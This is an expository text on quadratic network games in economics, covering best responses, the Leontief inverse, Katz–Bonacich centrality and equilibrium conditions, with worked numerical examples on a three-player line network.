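# Quadratic network games: best responses, equilibria and the spread of local shocks

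## Players, networks and the matrix that counts chains of influence

A quadratic network game models people, firms or other decision-makers whose choices affect one another through a network of links. Each player picks a number, such as hours of study or tonnes of output. The player's payoff is quadratic in that number and linear in a weighted sum of the neighbours' numbers. Each player's best choice is therefore a linear function of the neighbours' choices, so linear algebra is enough to work out how the group behaves and how far a disturbance to one player spreads. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, list conformist behaviour, crime and research agreements between competing firms among the subjects economists have studied with such payoffs.

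### Actions, payoffs and equilibrium

Each player i chooses a number, x_i, called an action. The payoff, u_i, measures how well player i does given everyone's actions. A best response is the action that maximises a player's payoff while the others' actions stay fixed.

Two friends are preparing for the same exam. Each gets more out of studying when the other studies too, because there is someone to ask. Suppose each friend's best response is one hour plus half the other's hours. If both study for one hour, each would do better with an hour and a half. If both study for two hours, neither gains by changing, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Two hours each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a list of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions.

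The friends' efforts are strategic complements, which means that a higher action by one raises the other's best response. With strategic substitutes, a higher action by one lowers it. A shared well is a typical example of substitutes, and *Networks of common property resources* (İlkılıç, 2010) models a version in which cities draw water from common sources. The more the cities take from a source in total, the more each unit costs, so one city's drawing weakens the other's incentive to draw. If all the model's parameters are 1 and two cities share one source, each city's best response is one third of (1 − the other's draw). A city alone at the source would take 1/3, while two cities take 1/4 each in equilibrium. Both would be better off at 1/5 each, but that is not an equilibrium because either could then gain by taking more.

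Whether actions are complements or substitutes depends on how one player's action changes another's incentive to act, rather than on who benefits. A household that clears snow from a shared path helps its neighbour but also gives the neighbour less reason to shovel, so the two efforts are substitutes. Ballester and colleagues express this distinction using a derivative. Actions are complements from i's side if a rise in x_j increases the marginal payoff to x_i, and substitutes if the rise reduces that marginal payoff.

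### The network matrix

With more than two players, the network matrix G records who affects whom. Its entry g_ij, in row i and column j, measures how strongly player j's action affects player i's payoff. A single number α, the interaction strength, scales all of these effects. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

The running example from here on has three players in a line, 1–2–3, with links of weight 1. Player 2 is a neighbour of both others, and players 1 and 3 have no direct link. Its matrix, with two of its powers, is:

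```
      0 1 0            1 0 1            0 2 0
G  =  1 0 1      G² =  0 2 0      G³ =  2 0 2
      0 1 0            1 0 1            0 2 0
```

The second row of G shows that player 2 responds to player 1 with weight 1, to itself with weight 0, and to player 3 with weight 1. The zeros on the diagonal mean that nobody is their own neighbour. Each column shows who responds to a given player. In the line, the rows and columns match, so G is symmetric, but other networks need not be. For example, a junior employee may copy a manager's hours while the manager ignores the junior's. Unless stated otherwise, each player in the line has a standalone incentive of b_i = 1, which is the action they would choose if nobody else's action mattered. We also set α = 0.5, so each extra unit of a neighbour's action raises a player's best response by half a unit.

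The same pattern appears in the water model. If one city draws from two sources and a second city draws from only one of them, there are three flows, and the flow from the shared source to the first city interacts with both of the others. When the parameters equal 1, İlkılıç's matrix of interactions between flows is the G above, although the flows are substitutes.

### Powers of G and chains of links

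Player 3 has no direct link to player 1 but can still affect player 1 through player 2. The matrix G² records these two-step routes. Its entry in row i and column j is the sum of g_ik × g_kj over all intermediaries k, and each product is non-zero only if i responds to k and k responds to j. In the line, the 1 in the top right corner of G² counts the chain in which player 1 responds to player 2, who responds to player 3. The 2 in the centre counts two chains that start and end at player 2, one through each neighbour.

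The weight of a chain is the product of the weights of its links. If player 1 responded to player 2 with weight 0.5 and player 2 responded to player 3 with weight 0.4, the two-link chain would have weight 0.2. Golub (2018) explains in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* that each entry of the k-th power of G is the total weight of all k-link chains between the two players it corresponds to. When all links have weight 1, each entry is the number of such chains.

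Ballester and colleagues write "paths" for what Golub calls "walks", while many graph theorists reserve "path" for a route that never visits the same point twice. The chains in the powers of G may revisit players, and chains that do so must be included in a game because players respond to each other. For example, if player 2 does more, player 1 responds, and player 2 then responds to player 1, which makes a chain of length two from player 2 back to player 2.

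Each link in a chain also multiplies its weight by α. With α = 0.5, chains of one, two and three links count for 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With substitutes α is negative, so chains with an odd number of links count negatively and chains with an even number count positively. In the water example, an increase in one outer flow reduces the middle flow, and the smaller middle flow raises the other outer flow. The two outer flows are therefore complements, although every direct link is between substitutes. In İlkılıç's equilibrium the outer flows are 2/7 each and the middle flow is 1/7.

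### What happens when G is applied again and again

The number of chains grows with their length while the factor α^k shrinks (for α between 0 and 1), and the outcome depends on which changes faster. We can compare them by repeatedly multiplying a list of numbers, one per player, by G. Each multiplication replaces a player's number with the weighted sum of the neighbours' numbers. The table starts with one unit for each player, listing players 1, 2 and 3 in order, and then repeats the calculation with α included.

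| Round | G alone | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.8, 1.6, 0.8 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.28, 1.28, 1.28 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.02, 2.05, 1.02 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.64, 1.64, 1.64 |

Under G alone, the numbers double every two rounds, an average growth factor of √2 per round. This factor is an eigenvalue of G, meaning a number λ such that some list e, not all zeros, satisfies Ge = λe. Multiplying this list by G multiplies every entry by λ. For the line, the eigenvalues solve λ³ − 2λ = 0, which gives √2, 0 and −√2. The list (1, √2, 1) grows by a factor of √2 each round. The list (1, 0, −1) becomes all zeros after one round, because the two ends cancel at player 2, and player 2, whose entry is 0, passes nothing to them. The list (1, −√2, 1) also grows in size by a factor of √2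 each round, but its entries change sign every time.

Any starting list is a mixture of these three. One unit each is about 0.85 of the first and 0.15 of the third. The third changes sign at each step, so the rows of the table alternate between two shapes instead of settling into one. Stachurski and Sargent (2022), in *Economic Networks*, call a network periodic if some whole number larger than 1 divides the length of every cycle in it, and illustrate this with a line of four points. Any line is periodic because a trip that returns to its starting point takes an even number of steps. A link between players 1 and 3 would close the triangle and allow round trips of three steps, so the proportions would settle down from any positive start.

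The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. For the line it is √2, about 1.41. When no entry of the matrix is negative, the spectral radius lies between the smallest and the largest row sum (here 1 and 2), so the row sums give a rough check on networks too large to solve by hand.

Multiplying G by α multiplies the spectral radius by the absolute value of α. At α = 0.5 the spectral radius is about 0.71, below 1, and the entries in the table shrink towards zero. At α = 0.8 it is about 1.13, and they grow. The threshold is α = 1/√2, or roughly 0.71. Stachurski and Sargent give the general result, the Neumann series lemma. If the spectral radius of αG is below 1, the infinite sum I + αG + α²G² + … converges to the inverse matrix (I − αG)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This inverse, the Leontief matrix L, adds up chains of every length, and multiplying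 it by the standalone incentives gives the equilibrium when no limit on actions binds. With complements, as α rises towards the threshold, ever longer chains matter and the equilibrium actions grow without bound; Golub writes that "feedback effects get out of control". With substitutes, the most negative eigenvalue of G, −√2 for the line network, separately helps determine whether the equilibrium is unique.

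### Where the matrix came from

Economists used this inverse decades before anyone applied it to a network game. In 1932 Wassily Leontief began to build a table of what each part of the US economy bought from every other part. *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli, 2001) reports that the detailed tables for 1919 and 1929 had 44 sectors, 41 of them producers. In 1929 the car industry bought $548 million of goods from the sector "other iron and steel" and produced $5,454 million worth of cars, so about ten cents of steel went into each dollar of cars. Leontief assumed that such ratios, called input coefficients, stay fixed as output changes. An extra order for cars then leads to an order for steel, which leads to orders for whatever steelmakers use, and the sum of powers adds up all these orders.

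Leontief's first papers on the subject appeared in 1936 and 1937, and the book in 1941. The early version was a closed system that determined everything from within, and Dorfman (1973), in *Wassily Leontief's Contribution to Economics*, points out that this made it unsuitable for studying disturbances from outside. Leontief published the "open" version, which can handle them, in 1944. Dorfman also points out that mathematicians had worked out the main theorems about these matrices by the time Leontief was born, in 1906. Leontief's contribution was to show that someone could fill in the table with real data and compute with it. The first solution on an automatic machine, for 42 sectors, took 56 hours.

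Sociologists reached a similar sum while trying to measure status. The usual index counted how many members of a group named a person in a survey. Katz (1953), in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, wanted it to depend also on who did the naming. Katz credited the psychologist Leon Festinger with the observation that powers of the choice matrix count chains. Each extra link multiplied a chain's weight by a factor a, which Katz treated as the probability that a link is effective. The method fails unless 1/a exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the choice matrix, the same condition as for the Neumann series. In an artificial group of six, A to F, with a = 0.5, A was chosen by only two people but moved ahead of F, who was chosen by four, because both of A's supporters had high status. B and C, who were chosen only by each other, fell from 0.2 on the old index to 0.04 on the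 new one.

Katz added up columns, since a column holds the choices that a person receives. Later work on games mostly adds up rows. The two sums are equal for a symmetric matrix like that of the line, but not in general, so it helps to check which one an author means by "centrality".

Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, let the factor be negative to account for bargaining experiments by Cook and colleagues in which the most central person did not do best. In one experiment, profitable links joined five people in a line, and each linked pair could divide 24 points. The person in the middle scored highest on conventional measures of centrality, yet the people on either side averaged about 14 of the 24 points when they dealt with the middle. They could also deal with the people at the ends of the line, who had no other profitable option, so they needed the middle less. With a positive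 factor, which suits the spread of information, Bonacich's formula ranks the middle first. With a negative one, it ranks the middle's two neighbours first, in line with the experiment. Bonacich wrote that Katz had not interpreted the factor, which is wrong given Katz's probabilities, but the negative case was new. It closely resembles strategic substitutes, though nobody in Bonacich's model chooses an action.

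In the game studied by Ballester and colleagues, each player chooses an effort level. Some pairs of players are stronger complements than others, and all pairs may also compete to the same extent. They proved that if a player's own returns diminish fast enough relative to the largest eigenvalue of the network, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which each player's effort is proportional to their Bonacich centrality. Their result thus predicts behaviour from a score that sociologists had proposed to describe status. They call their payoffs "linear-quadratic", but in control theory a "linear-quadratic game" usually means a dynamic game in which a state changes over time.

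## The quadratic payoff and the best response it yields

### From the payoff to the best response

In a quadratic network game, player i's payoff is

```
u_i = b_i x_i − x_i²/2 + α x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j
```

The term b_i x_i gives player i a benefit of b_i per unit of action, whatever the others do. The term −x_i²/2 lowers the payoff by an amount that grows faster than the action. The first unit lowers it by 0.5 and the second by another 1.5. The last term links the players. Each unit of the neighbours' weighted total, Σ_j g_ij x_j, adds α to the value of every unit that player i chooses. A shock ε_i adds to b_i.

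To find the best response, we differentiate with respect to x_i and hold the other actions fixed. Since g_ii = 0, the sum does not contain x_i, and the derivative is b_i − x_i + α Σ_j g_ij x_j. Setting it to zero gives

```
x_i = b_i + α Σ_j g_ij x_j
```

The second derivative is −1, so this is a maximum whatever the neighbours do. If players 1 and 3 in the line both choose 1, player 2's payoff from choosing x is 2x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 2 with a value of 2. The payoff is 1.5 at both x = 1 and x = 3.

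The response is linear because the marginal cost of the action is x_i, while the marginal benefit rises in proportion to the neighbours' total. If the cost were x_i³/3, the marginal cost would be x_i², and the best response would be the square root of b_i + α Σ_j g_ij x_j. An extra unit from a neighbour would then change x_i by less when the neighbours' total was already high.

If r_i is player i's best response, the payoff can be written as r_i²/2 − (x_i − r_i)²/2. A player who misses the best response therefore loses (x_i − r_i)²/2, which depends only on the size of the miss and not on its direction. In equilibrium x_i = r_i for everyone, so each player's payoff is x_i²/2. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Networks, Shocks, and Systemic Risk*, use this to write the total equilibrium payoff as half the sum of squared actions. In the line, the actions 3, 4 and 3 are best responses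 to one another (1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4), and the payoffs are 4.5, 8 and 4.5.

The cost term has the same coefficient for every player, but the model can also handle unequal costs. If player i's cost is c_i x_i²/2, the best response is x_i = b_i/c_i + (α/c_i) Σ_j g_ij x_j, which is the standard form with b_i/c_i in place of b_i and g_ij/c_i in place of g_ij. For example, if player 2 in the line has c_2 = 2, the second row of G becomes 0.5, 0, 0.5 and player 2's standalone incentive becomes 0.5. The new matrix is not symmetric, so results that require symmetry don't apply to it directly. Treating √c_i x_i as player i's action restores symmetry, because the weight between i and j becomes g_ij/√(c_i c_j) in both directions. However, the rescaled actions no longer add up to total activity, and dividing player i's payoff by c_i to get the first form changes how much that player counts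 in a sum of payoffs.

### When the neighbours' influence is not linear

A player's cost can be quadratic in their own action even when the neighbours' influence is non-linear. In *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017), each player minimises x_i²/2 − x_i f(z_i + y_i), where z_i is the neighbours' weighted total and y_i is a shock. The best response is x_i = f(z_i + y_i). Parise and Ozdaglar call any such game "quadratic" and keep "linear-quadratic" for games in which the interaction function f is also linear. If f is the square root and there are no shocks, a rise in the neighbours' total from 1 to 4 lifts the best response from 1 to 2, but a further rise from 4 to 7 lifts it only to about 2.65. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) gives races and tournaments as its example of a non-linear best response.

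Acemoglu and colleagues start from the same payoff but call the linear case, f(z) = αz, "quadratic". In their version α also multiplies the shock, so a shock of 1 raises the player's best response by α rather than by 1.

### Total or average

So far each player has responded to the neighbours' total. Much empirical work on peer effects instead uses the linear-in-means model, which assumes that people respond to their friends' average. The best response keeps its form, but we divide each row of G by its sum. In the line, the second row becomes 0.5, 0, 0.5 and the others stay the same.

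One motive for following the average is conformity. *Networks And Productivity* (2024), a study of economists during the COVID-19 pandemic, includes a penalty of (λ/2)(x_i − x̄_i)², where x̄_i is the average among i's peers. Suppose a player also has an ideal action y_i and loses (x_i − y_i)²/2 by departing from it. Minimizing the combined loss gives x_i = (y_i + λx̄_i)/(1 + λ). This is the standard best response with α = λ/(1 + λ) and b_i = (1 − α)y_i. Golub describes the same coordination game, in which the weights on the player's own ideal and on the neighbours' actions sum to 1.

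The two versions give different predictions when a player gains a friend. For a player with b_i = 1, α = 0.5 and one friend who chooses 2, the best response is 2 in either version. The table shows how the best response changes if the player gains a second friend and the first friend's action stays at 2.

| New friend's action | Response to total | Response to average |
|---|---|---|
| No new friend | 2 | 2 |
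| 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Adding any active friend raises a player's action if the payoff depends on the total of friends' actions, but if it depends on their average, the new friend must be more active than the player's existing friends are on average.

The difference remains after everyone has adjusted. With α = 0.25, the equilibrium actions in the line are about 1.43, 1.71 and 1.43 when players respond to the total, and a new link between players 1 and 3 raises all three to 2. When players respond to the average, everyone chooses 4/3 both before and after the link forms. More generally, if all players have the same b_i and respond to the average, they all choose the same action in any network where everyone has a neighbour, regardless of how central they are.

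*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) treats the average as one member of a family of peer norms, and *Quantile Peer Effect Models* (2025) replaces it with quantiles of the friends' actions. If a student's three friends study for 1, 1 and 4 hours, the average is 2 but the median is 1, so the friend who studies for 4 hours has little influence on a student who follows the median.

### Four models with the same best response

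Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, show that games with quite different payoffs share linear best responses. One part of their general payoff is highest when x_i equals b_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j and falls symmetrically on either side. The other part can be any function of the other players' actions, because player i has no control over it.

**Local public goods.** Each player provides something that neighbours can also use, such as information. Bramoullé and Kranton studied this case in 2007. The payoff is B(x_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) − κ_i x_i, where B is a benefit that rises ever more slowly and κ_i is the cost per unit. Player i adds to the good until the marginal benefit has fallen to κ_i. This happens when the total in brackets reaches b_i, the amount i would provide alone. Player i therefore makes up the difference between b_i and what the neighbours' provision contributes: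 x_i = b_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j, or zero if that is negative. This is the same best response as in the quadratic game with substitutes, although the cost is linear and the benefit need not be quadratic.

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and each firm's price falls as it and its rivals produce more. If firm i's price is A − x_i − s Σ_j g_ij x_j and each unit costs c to make, its profit is x_i(A − c − x_i − s Σ_j g_ij x_j). The derivative with respect to x_i is zero at x_i = (A − c)/2 − (s/2) Σ_j g_ij x_j. The standalone incentive is therefore half the gap between A and the unit cost, and δ = s/2.

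**Opinion formation.** In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people repeatedly average their neighbours' current opinions with their own initial opinion. Parise and Ozdaglar express this as a game in which person i chooses an opinion x_i to minimise (x_i − z_i)² + θ_i(x_i − y_i)², where z_i is the neighbours' average opinion, y_i is i's initial opinion and θ_i measures stubbornness. The best response is (z_i + θ_i y_i)/(1 + θ_i), as in the conformity model. Someone with θ_i = 3 and an initial opinion of 0, whose neighbours are all at 1, moves to 0.25. The original model doesn't assume that people optimise, but each round of averaging is also a round of best responses, and the opinions converge to the game's Nash equilibrium.

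**Pricing with consumption externalities.** *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities* (Candogan, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2011) considers a monopolist selling a product that people use more when their friends use it, such as an online game. The monopolist sets a price p_i for each consumer, who then chooses a quantity x_i. Consumer i's payoff is a_i x_i − k_i x_i² + x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j − p_i x_i, where k_i is the coefficient written b_i in the paper. The best response is (a_i − p_i)/(2k_i) + (1/(2k_i)) Σ_j g_ij x_j, or zero if that is negative. The price affects only the standalone incentive, so a discount for one consumer spreads through the network just as a positive shock to that incentive would.

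### A factor of 2 and a sign

*Targeting in social networks with anonymized information* (2020) considers a monopolist who can charge each consumer the full value of what they consume. The monopolist's profit is then the sum of all consumers' payoffs, with the unit cost of production in place of the price. Every link appears twice in this sum, once in the payoff of each person it connects. If the links are symmetric, the derivative of the sum with respect to x_i therefore contains 2α Σ_j g_ij x_j, while the derivative of consumer i's own payoff contains α Σ_j g_ij x_j.

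The same doubling occurs in the textbook by Stachurski and Sargent, which gives player k the payoff −x_k²/2 + α x′Ax + x_k ε_k, where A is a symmetric network matrix. The term x′Ax sums a_ij x_i x_j over all i and j, so it includes links that do not involve player k and counts each of k's own links twice. Its derivative with respect to x_k is 2 Σ_j a_kj x_j, so the best response to the printed payoff is ε_k + 2α Σ_j a_kj x_j.

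Their exercise asks for a proof that the equilibrium is (I − αA)⁻¹ε. That answer is right for the payoff in the chapter they cite by Acemoglu and colleagues, except that the chapter also multiplies the shock by α. The interaction term in that chapter's payoff, α x_k Σ_j a_kj x_j, includes only the player's own links and counts each of them once. In the line with α = 0.25 and every ε_k = 1, the exercise's formula gives 1.43, 1.71 and 1.43, but the printed payoff leads to 3, 4 and 3. Changing α to α/2 in the printed payoff would also produce the right best response, although each player would benefit from links between other people.

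Bramoullé and Kranton also make a slip in the squared form of their payoff, putting a minus sign in front of δ where their best responses require a plus. As written, the payoff would turn their substitutes into complements.

### What the payoff assumes about preferences

Candogan and colleagues defend the quadratic form because it is easy to analyse and is a good second-order approximation to other concave payoffs. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, instead looked for the conditions on a player's preferences that lead to exactly this form. They call two payoff functions strategically equivalent if, for every list of opponents' actions, both rank the player's own actions in the same order. If a player's continuous preferences over real-valued actions meet four conditions, they are strategically equivalent to the linear-quadratic payoff.

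*Strategic separability* means that a player's ranking of their own actions can be represented by a sum of terms, one for each opponent, where each term depends only on the player's action and that opponent's action. The main idea is that a change by one opponent always pushes the player in the same direction, whatever the others do. Someone who likes Ann and Bob but cannot bear them together violates this, because Ann's arrival at a party is a reason to go if Bob is absent and a reason to stay away if he is there. To derive separability from this idea, Root and Sadler also need technical conditions, including at least three opponents who can each change which of any two actions the player prefers, whatever the others do.

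*A constant rate of substitution* means that one more unit from opponent j always has the same effect on the player's ranking as a fixed number of units from opponent k. That number is g_ij/g_ik in the linear-quadratic payoff. Combined with separability, this condition gives a payoff of the form B(x_i) + C(x_i) Σ_j g_ij x_j, for some functions B and C. The proof raises one opponent's action and lowers another's so that the ranking stays the same. Apart from parts that do not affect the interaction, each opponent's term h must then satisfy h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t), and the only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin.

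*Linear best replies* are the third condition, and one might expect them to finish the job. They do not, because they say nothing about how the player ranks actions other than the best one. Root and Sadler's example is

```
u_i = (b_i − x_i) e^(x_i) + e^(x_i) Σ_j g_ij x_j
```

The derivative of the payoff is e^(x_i) times (b_i − 1 − x_i + Σ_j g_ij x_j), so the best response is x_i = b_i − 1 + Σ_j g_ij x_j. It is linear, as in the standard game, but equal deviations above and below it no longer reduce the payoff by the same amount. If b_i = 1 and the neighbours' weighted total is 1, the best action is 1, with a payoff of about 2.72. Choosing 0 gives 2, while choosing 2 gives 0.

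*Midpoint indifference* rules this example out. Suppose one action is the best response to one list of opponents' actions, and another action is the best response to a second list. The condition requires the player to be indifferent between the two actions when the opponents play the average of the two lists. In the exponential example, 0 is best against a total of 0 and 2 is best against a total of 2, but against a total of 1 the player strictly prefers 0. Together with the other conditions, midpoint indifference forces C to be linear and B to be quadratic.

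If players can choose any number, the exponential game has the same equilibria as the linear-quadratic game with the same best responses. The equilibria can differ when choices are restricted. Suppose only 0 and 2 are available and the unrestricted best response is 1.1. A player with the linear-quadratic payoff picks 2, the nearer option. With the exponential payoff, 0 yields 2.1 and 2 yields about 0.74, so the player picks 0. Bramoullé and Kranton treat games with two actions as restricted versions of games with continuous actions, which works only because their payoffs fall off symmetrically around the best response.

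### Same choices, different welfare

Strategically equivalent games have the same equilibria, but players' payoffs at those equilibria can differ. Adding any function of the other players' actions to u_i leaves player i's choices unchanged, yet it can reverse whether i gains or loses when a neighbour does more.

We cannot tell from the best responses alone whether players are doing too much or too little, as two of the models above show. Suppose two firms sell at a price that exceeds unit cost by 2 minus their total output. Each firm's best response is 1 minus half the other's output. Now suppose two neighbours provide a public good with B(s) = 2√s, κ_i = 1 and δ = 0.5. They have the same best responses as the firms, so each player chooses 2/3 in equilibrium in both games. But the firms would maximise their combined profit by producing 1/2 each, while the neighbours would maximise their combined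 payoff by providing 3/2 each.

Root and Sadler compare two payoffs in an example with complements. The first is b_i x_i − x_i² + x_i ln(S), where S is the neighbours' weighted total, and the second is −e^(x_i) − e^(b_i − x_i) S. Under both, the player prefers a higher action x′ to a lower action x exactly when S exceeds e^(x + x′ − b_i). With b_i = 1, a rise in S from 1 to about 2.72 moves the best response from 0.5 to 1 in both cases. But the payoff at the best response rises from 0.25 to 1 under the first and falls from about −3.30 to −5.44 under the second. Root and Sadler conclude that their simplified payoffs are safe for finding equilibria and seeing how they change, but that welfare analysis needs more caution.

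The problem also arises with peer effects. *Quantile Peer Effect Models* notes that a researcher can write the social part of the payoff as a spillover, where friends' effort makes one's own more productive, or as conformity. Suppose a student responds to the friends' average with b_i = 1 and α = 0.5. If the average rises from 2 to 3, the student moves from 2 to 2.5 under either payoff. The student's payoff rises from 2 to 3.125 with spillovers, but falls from 0 to −0.25 with conformity (λ = 1 and an ideal of 2), because the friends have moved away from the student's ideal.

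People without friends can help separate the two explanations, and *Identification of Heterogeneous Peer Effects* (2024) requires them in the data for this purpose. A student with no friends has nobody to conform to and chooses their ideal action. Suppose such a student studies 1 hour, and an otherwise identical student has friends who average 1 hour. With α = 0.5, the second student studies 1.5 hours if the effect is a spillover but only 1 hour if it is conformity. The comparison relies on the two students being alike in everything but their friendships.

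## Solving for the equilibrium when no limit on actions binds

### One equation for all players

In an equilibrium, every player's best response has to hold at the same time. For the line with α = 0.5 and every b_i = 1, that gives three equations: x_1 = 1 + 0.5x_2, x_2 = 1 + 0.5(x_1 + x_3) and x_3 = 1 + 0.5x_2. If x is the list of actions and b the list of standalone incentives, any number of such equations fits into one:

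```
x = b + αGx,   so   (I − αG)x = b   and   x = (I − αG)⁻¹b = Lb
```

The last step works only if I − αG has an inverse. For the line it does:

```
            1    −0.5    0              1.5   1   0.5
I − αG  =  −0.5    1   −0.5       L  =   1    2    1
            0    −0.5    1              0.5   1   1.5
```

When every b_i is 1, each action is the sum of its row of L, so the actions are 3, 4 and 3. For other incentives, we multiply L by the vector of new b_i values. For example, if b_3 is 3 and the others are still 1, the actions are 4, 6 and 6.

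The entry l_ij is the amount by which player i's equilibrium action rises when b_j rises by 1. The centre entry of L is 2, so an extra unit of incentive for player 2 raises player 2's own action by two units. One unit is the direct response, and the other comes back through the neighbours. There are two chains of length two from player 2 back to player 2, four of length four and eight of length six, so the entry is 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 8 × 0.015625 + … = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2.

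The same expansion works for the whole list of actions, x = b + αGb + α²G²b + …. Stachurski and Sargent give a short argument for this. Let S be the infinite sum I + αG + α²G² + …. Multiplying S by αG and adding I gives S again, so (I − αG)S = I, and S is the inverse of I − αG. The harder part of the proof is showing that the sum converges.

### What a small enough interaction strength secures

If players may choose any real number, including negative ones, we don't need the sum to converge. Each player's payoff has a single peak, at the best response, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the solutions of (I − αG)x = b. There is exactly one solution when I − αG is invertible, which it is unless 1/α is an eigenvalue of G. For the line, the exceptions are α = 1/√2 and α = −1/√2. At α = 1/√2, the equations have no solution if b = (1, 1, 1). If b = (1, 0, −1), they have infinitely many, because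 adding any multiple of (1, √2, 1) to one solution produces another.

The coordination game in Golub's 2018 lecture note has the same feature. Each player puts weight α on the average of their neighbours' actions and 1 − α on their own ideal. At α = 1 the ideals drop out, and any action that everyone shares is an equilibrium. For every α below 1 there is exactly one equilibrium. Suppose the players in the line have ideals 0, 4 and 0. At α = 0.5 they choose about 1.33, 2.67 and 1.33, and at α = 0.9 about 1.89, 2.11 and 1.89. As α approaches 1, all three actions approach 2. This limit is a weighted average of the ideals, with weight 1/2 on player 2's and 1/4 on each of the others, because players 1 and 3 have only player 2 as a neighbour, while player 2 has both of them.

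With complements and non-negative incentives, the condition αρ(G) < 1, where ρ(G) is the spectral radius of G, guarantees that the inverse exists and that the sum over chains converges. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so nobody chooses less than their standalone incentive, and a rule against negative actions never binds. Repeated best responses also lead to the equilibrium. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, describes a process in which all players start from arbitrary actions and, in each period, respond to what the others did in the period before. The table shows this process on the line at α = 0.5 from two starting points.

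| Round | Starting from zero | Starting from 10, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 6, 1 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2, 1.5 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2.5, 2 | 2, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 2.25, 3, 2.25 | 3.5, 3, 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.5, 3.25, 2.5 | 2.5, 4.5, 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.63, 3.5, 2.63 | 3.25, 3.5, 3.25 |

When the actions start from zero, each round adds the contribution of chains one link longer, so the actions rise towards 3, 4 and 3. From the other start, they alternately overshoot and undershoot these values. Each round multiplies the list of gaps between the actions and the equilibrium by αG, so the gaps shrink to zero whether they are positive or negative.

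The spectral radius of αG is at most its largest row sum, so it is below 1 if every row adds up to less than 1. The same is true of columns. This test is sufficient but not necessary. At α = 0.5, player 2's row in the line adds up to exactly 1, so the line fails the row test even though its spectral radius is only 0.71. Parise and Ozdaglar, in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, use a version of the row test for games with non-linear responses and limits on actions. They recommend it for directed networks in which each player responds to only a few others.

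### Past the threshold

In the line, each end player's equilibrium action is (1 + α)/(1 − 2α²) and the middle player's is (1 + 2α)/(1 − 2α²). The denominator reaches zero at the threshold, α ≈ 0.707.

| α | Players 1 and 3 | Player 2 | Player 2 relative to an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 5.71 | 7.86 | 1.38 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 120 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | −6.43 | −9.29 | 1.44 |

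The last row solves the equations. If player 2 chooses −9.29, each end's best response is 1 + 0.8 × (−9.29) = −6.43. If negative actions were possible, this would be the only equilibrium. But raising any player's standalone incentive would lower everybody's action, and repeated best responses would move away from the equilibrium after almost any small disturbance.

If the actions are hours or tonnes, they cannot be negative, and the game has no equilibrium. A player with b_i = 1 whose neighbours choose zero or more will choose at least 1, so the limit at zero never binds and any equilibrium must solve the linear equations. Adding up the best responses with weights 1, √2 and 1 gives T = 3.41 + 1.13T, where T = x_1 + √2 x_2 + x_3, and no positive T satisfies this. The weighted total of the players' best responses is always larger than that of their current actions. Golub writes that "no finite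 solution exists" once the spectral radius exceeds 1, which is right for non-negative actions, but the linear equations still have a negative solution. A computer will return it without any warning, so it is worth checking the spectral radius first. In practice something would stop the escalation, such as the number of hours in a day, and the outcome would be a corner equilibrium, in which some actions are at a limit.

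As α rises toward the threshold, the actions grow without bound, but their proportions converge. The last column of the table approaches √2, the ratio of the middle entry to either end entry in the list (1, √2, 1). Multiplying this list by G scales it by G's spectral radius, and its entries are the players' eigenvector centralities. Golub points out that the standalone incentives matter less for the proportions as α approaches the threshold. Suppose only player 1 has any standalone incentive, so that b = (1, 0, 0). At α = 0.5 the actions are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and player 1 does the most. At α = 0.7 they are 25.5, 35 and 24.5, which is close to the proportions (1, √2, 1) set by the shape of the line alone.

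### Who does the most and who moves the total

When every standalone incentive is 1, player i's action is the sum of row i of L, which is the player's Katz–Bonacich centrality. It counts all the chains that start at the player, giving longer chains less weight, so players with the same number of links can have different centralities. Golub draws a seven-player network with a dense cluster at one end and a tail at the other. Among players with two links, those in the cluster are more central than those in the tail because more chains start from them.

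The name Katz-Bonacich centrality covers several slightly different scores. Katz left out the chain of length zero, which would make the line's scores 2, 3 and 2 at α = 0.5. Bonacich also left it out but divided the result by α, which gives 4, 6 and 4 before rescaling. Ballester and colleagues kept the chain of length zero, which gives 3, 4 and 3. All three rank the players the same way, but only the last is proportional to equilibrium actions.

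A player's influence, v_i, is the sum of column i of L, which is how much total activity rises when b_i rises by 1. Golub calls this "keyness" and notes that, because the total is linear in b_i, the same slope applies to a change of any size as long as no limit on actions binds. In a symmetric network, row i and column i of L have the same sum, so with equal incentives the most active players also have the most influence. With unequal incentives, this may not hold even in a symmetric network. For example, with b = (1, 1, 3), players 2 and 3 both choose 6, but raising player 2's incentive by 1 adds 4 to the total, while raising player 3's by 1 adds only 3.

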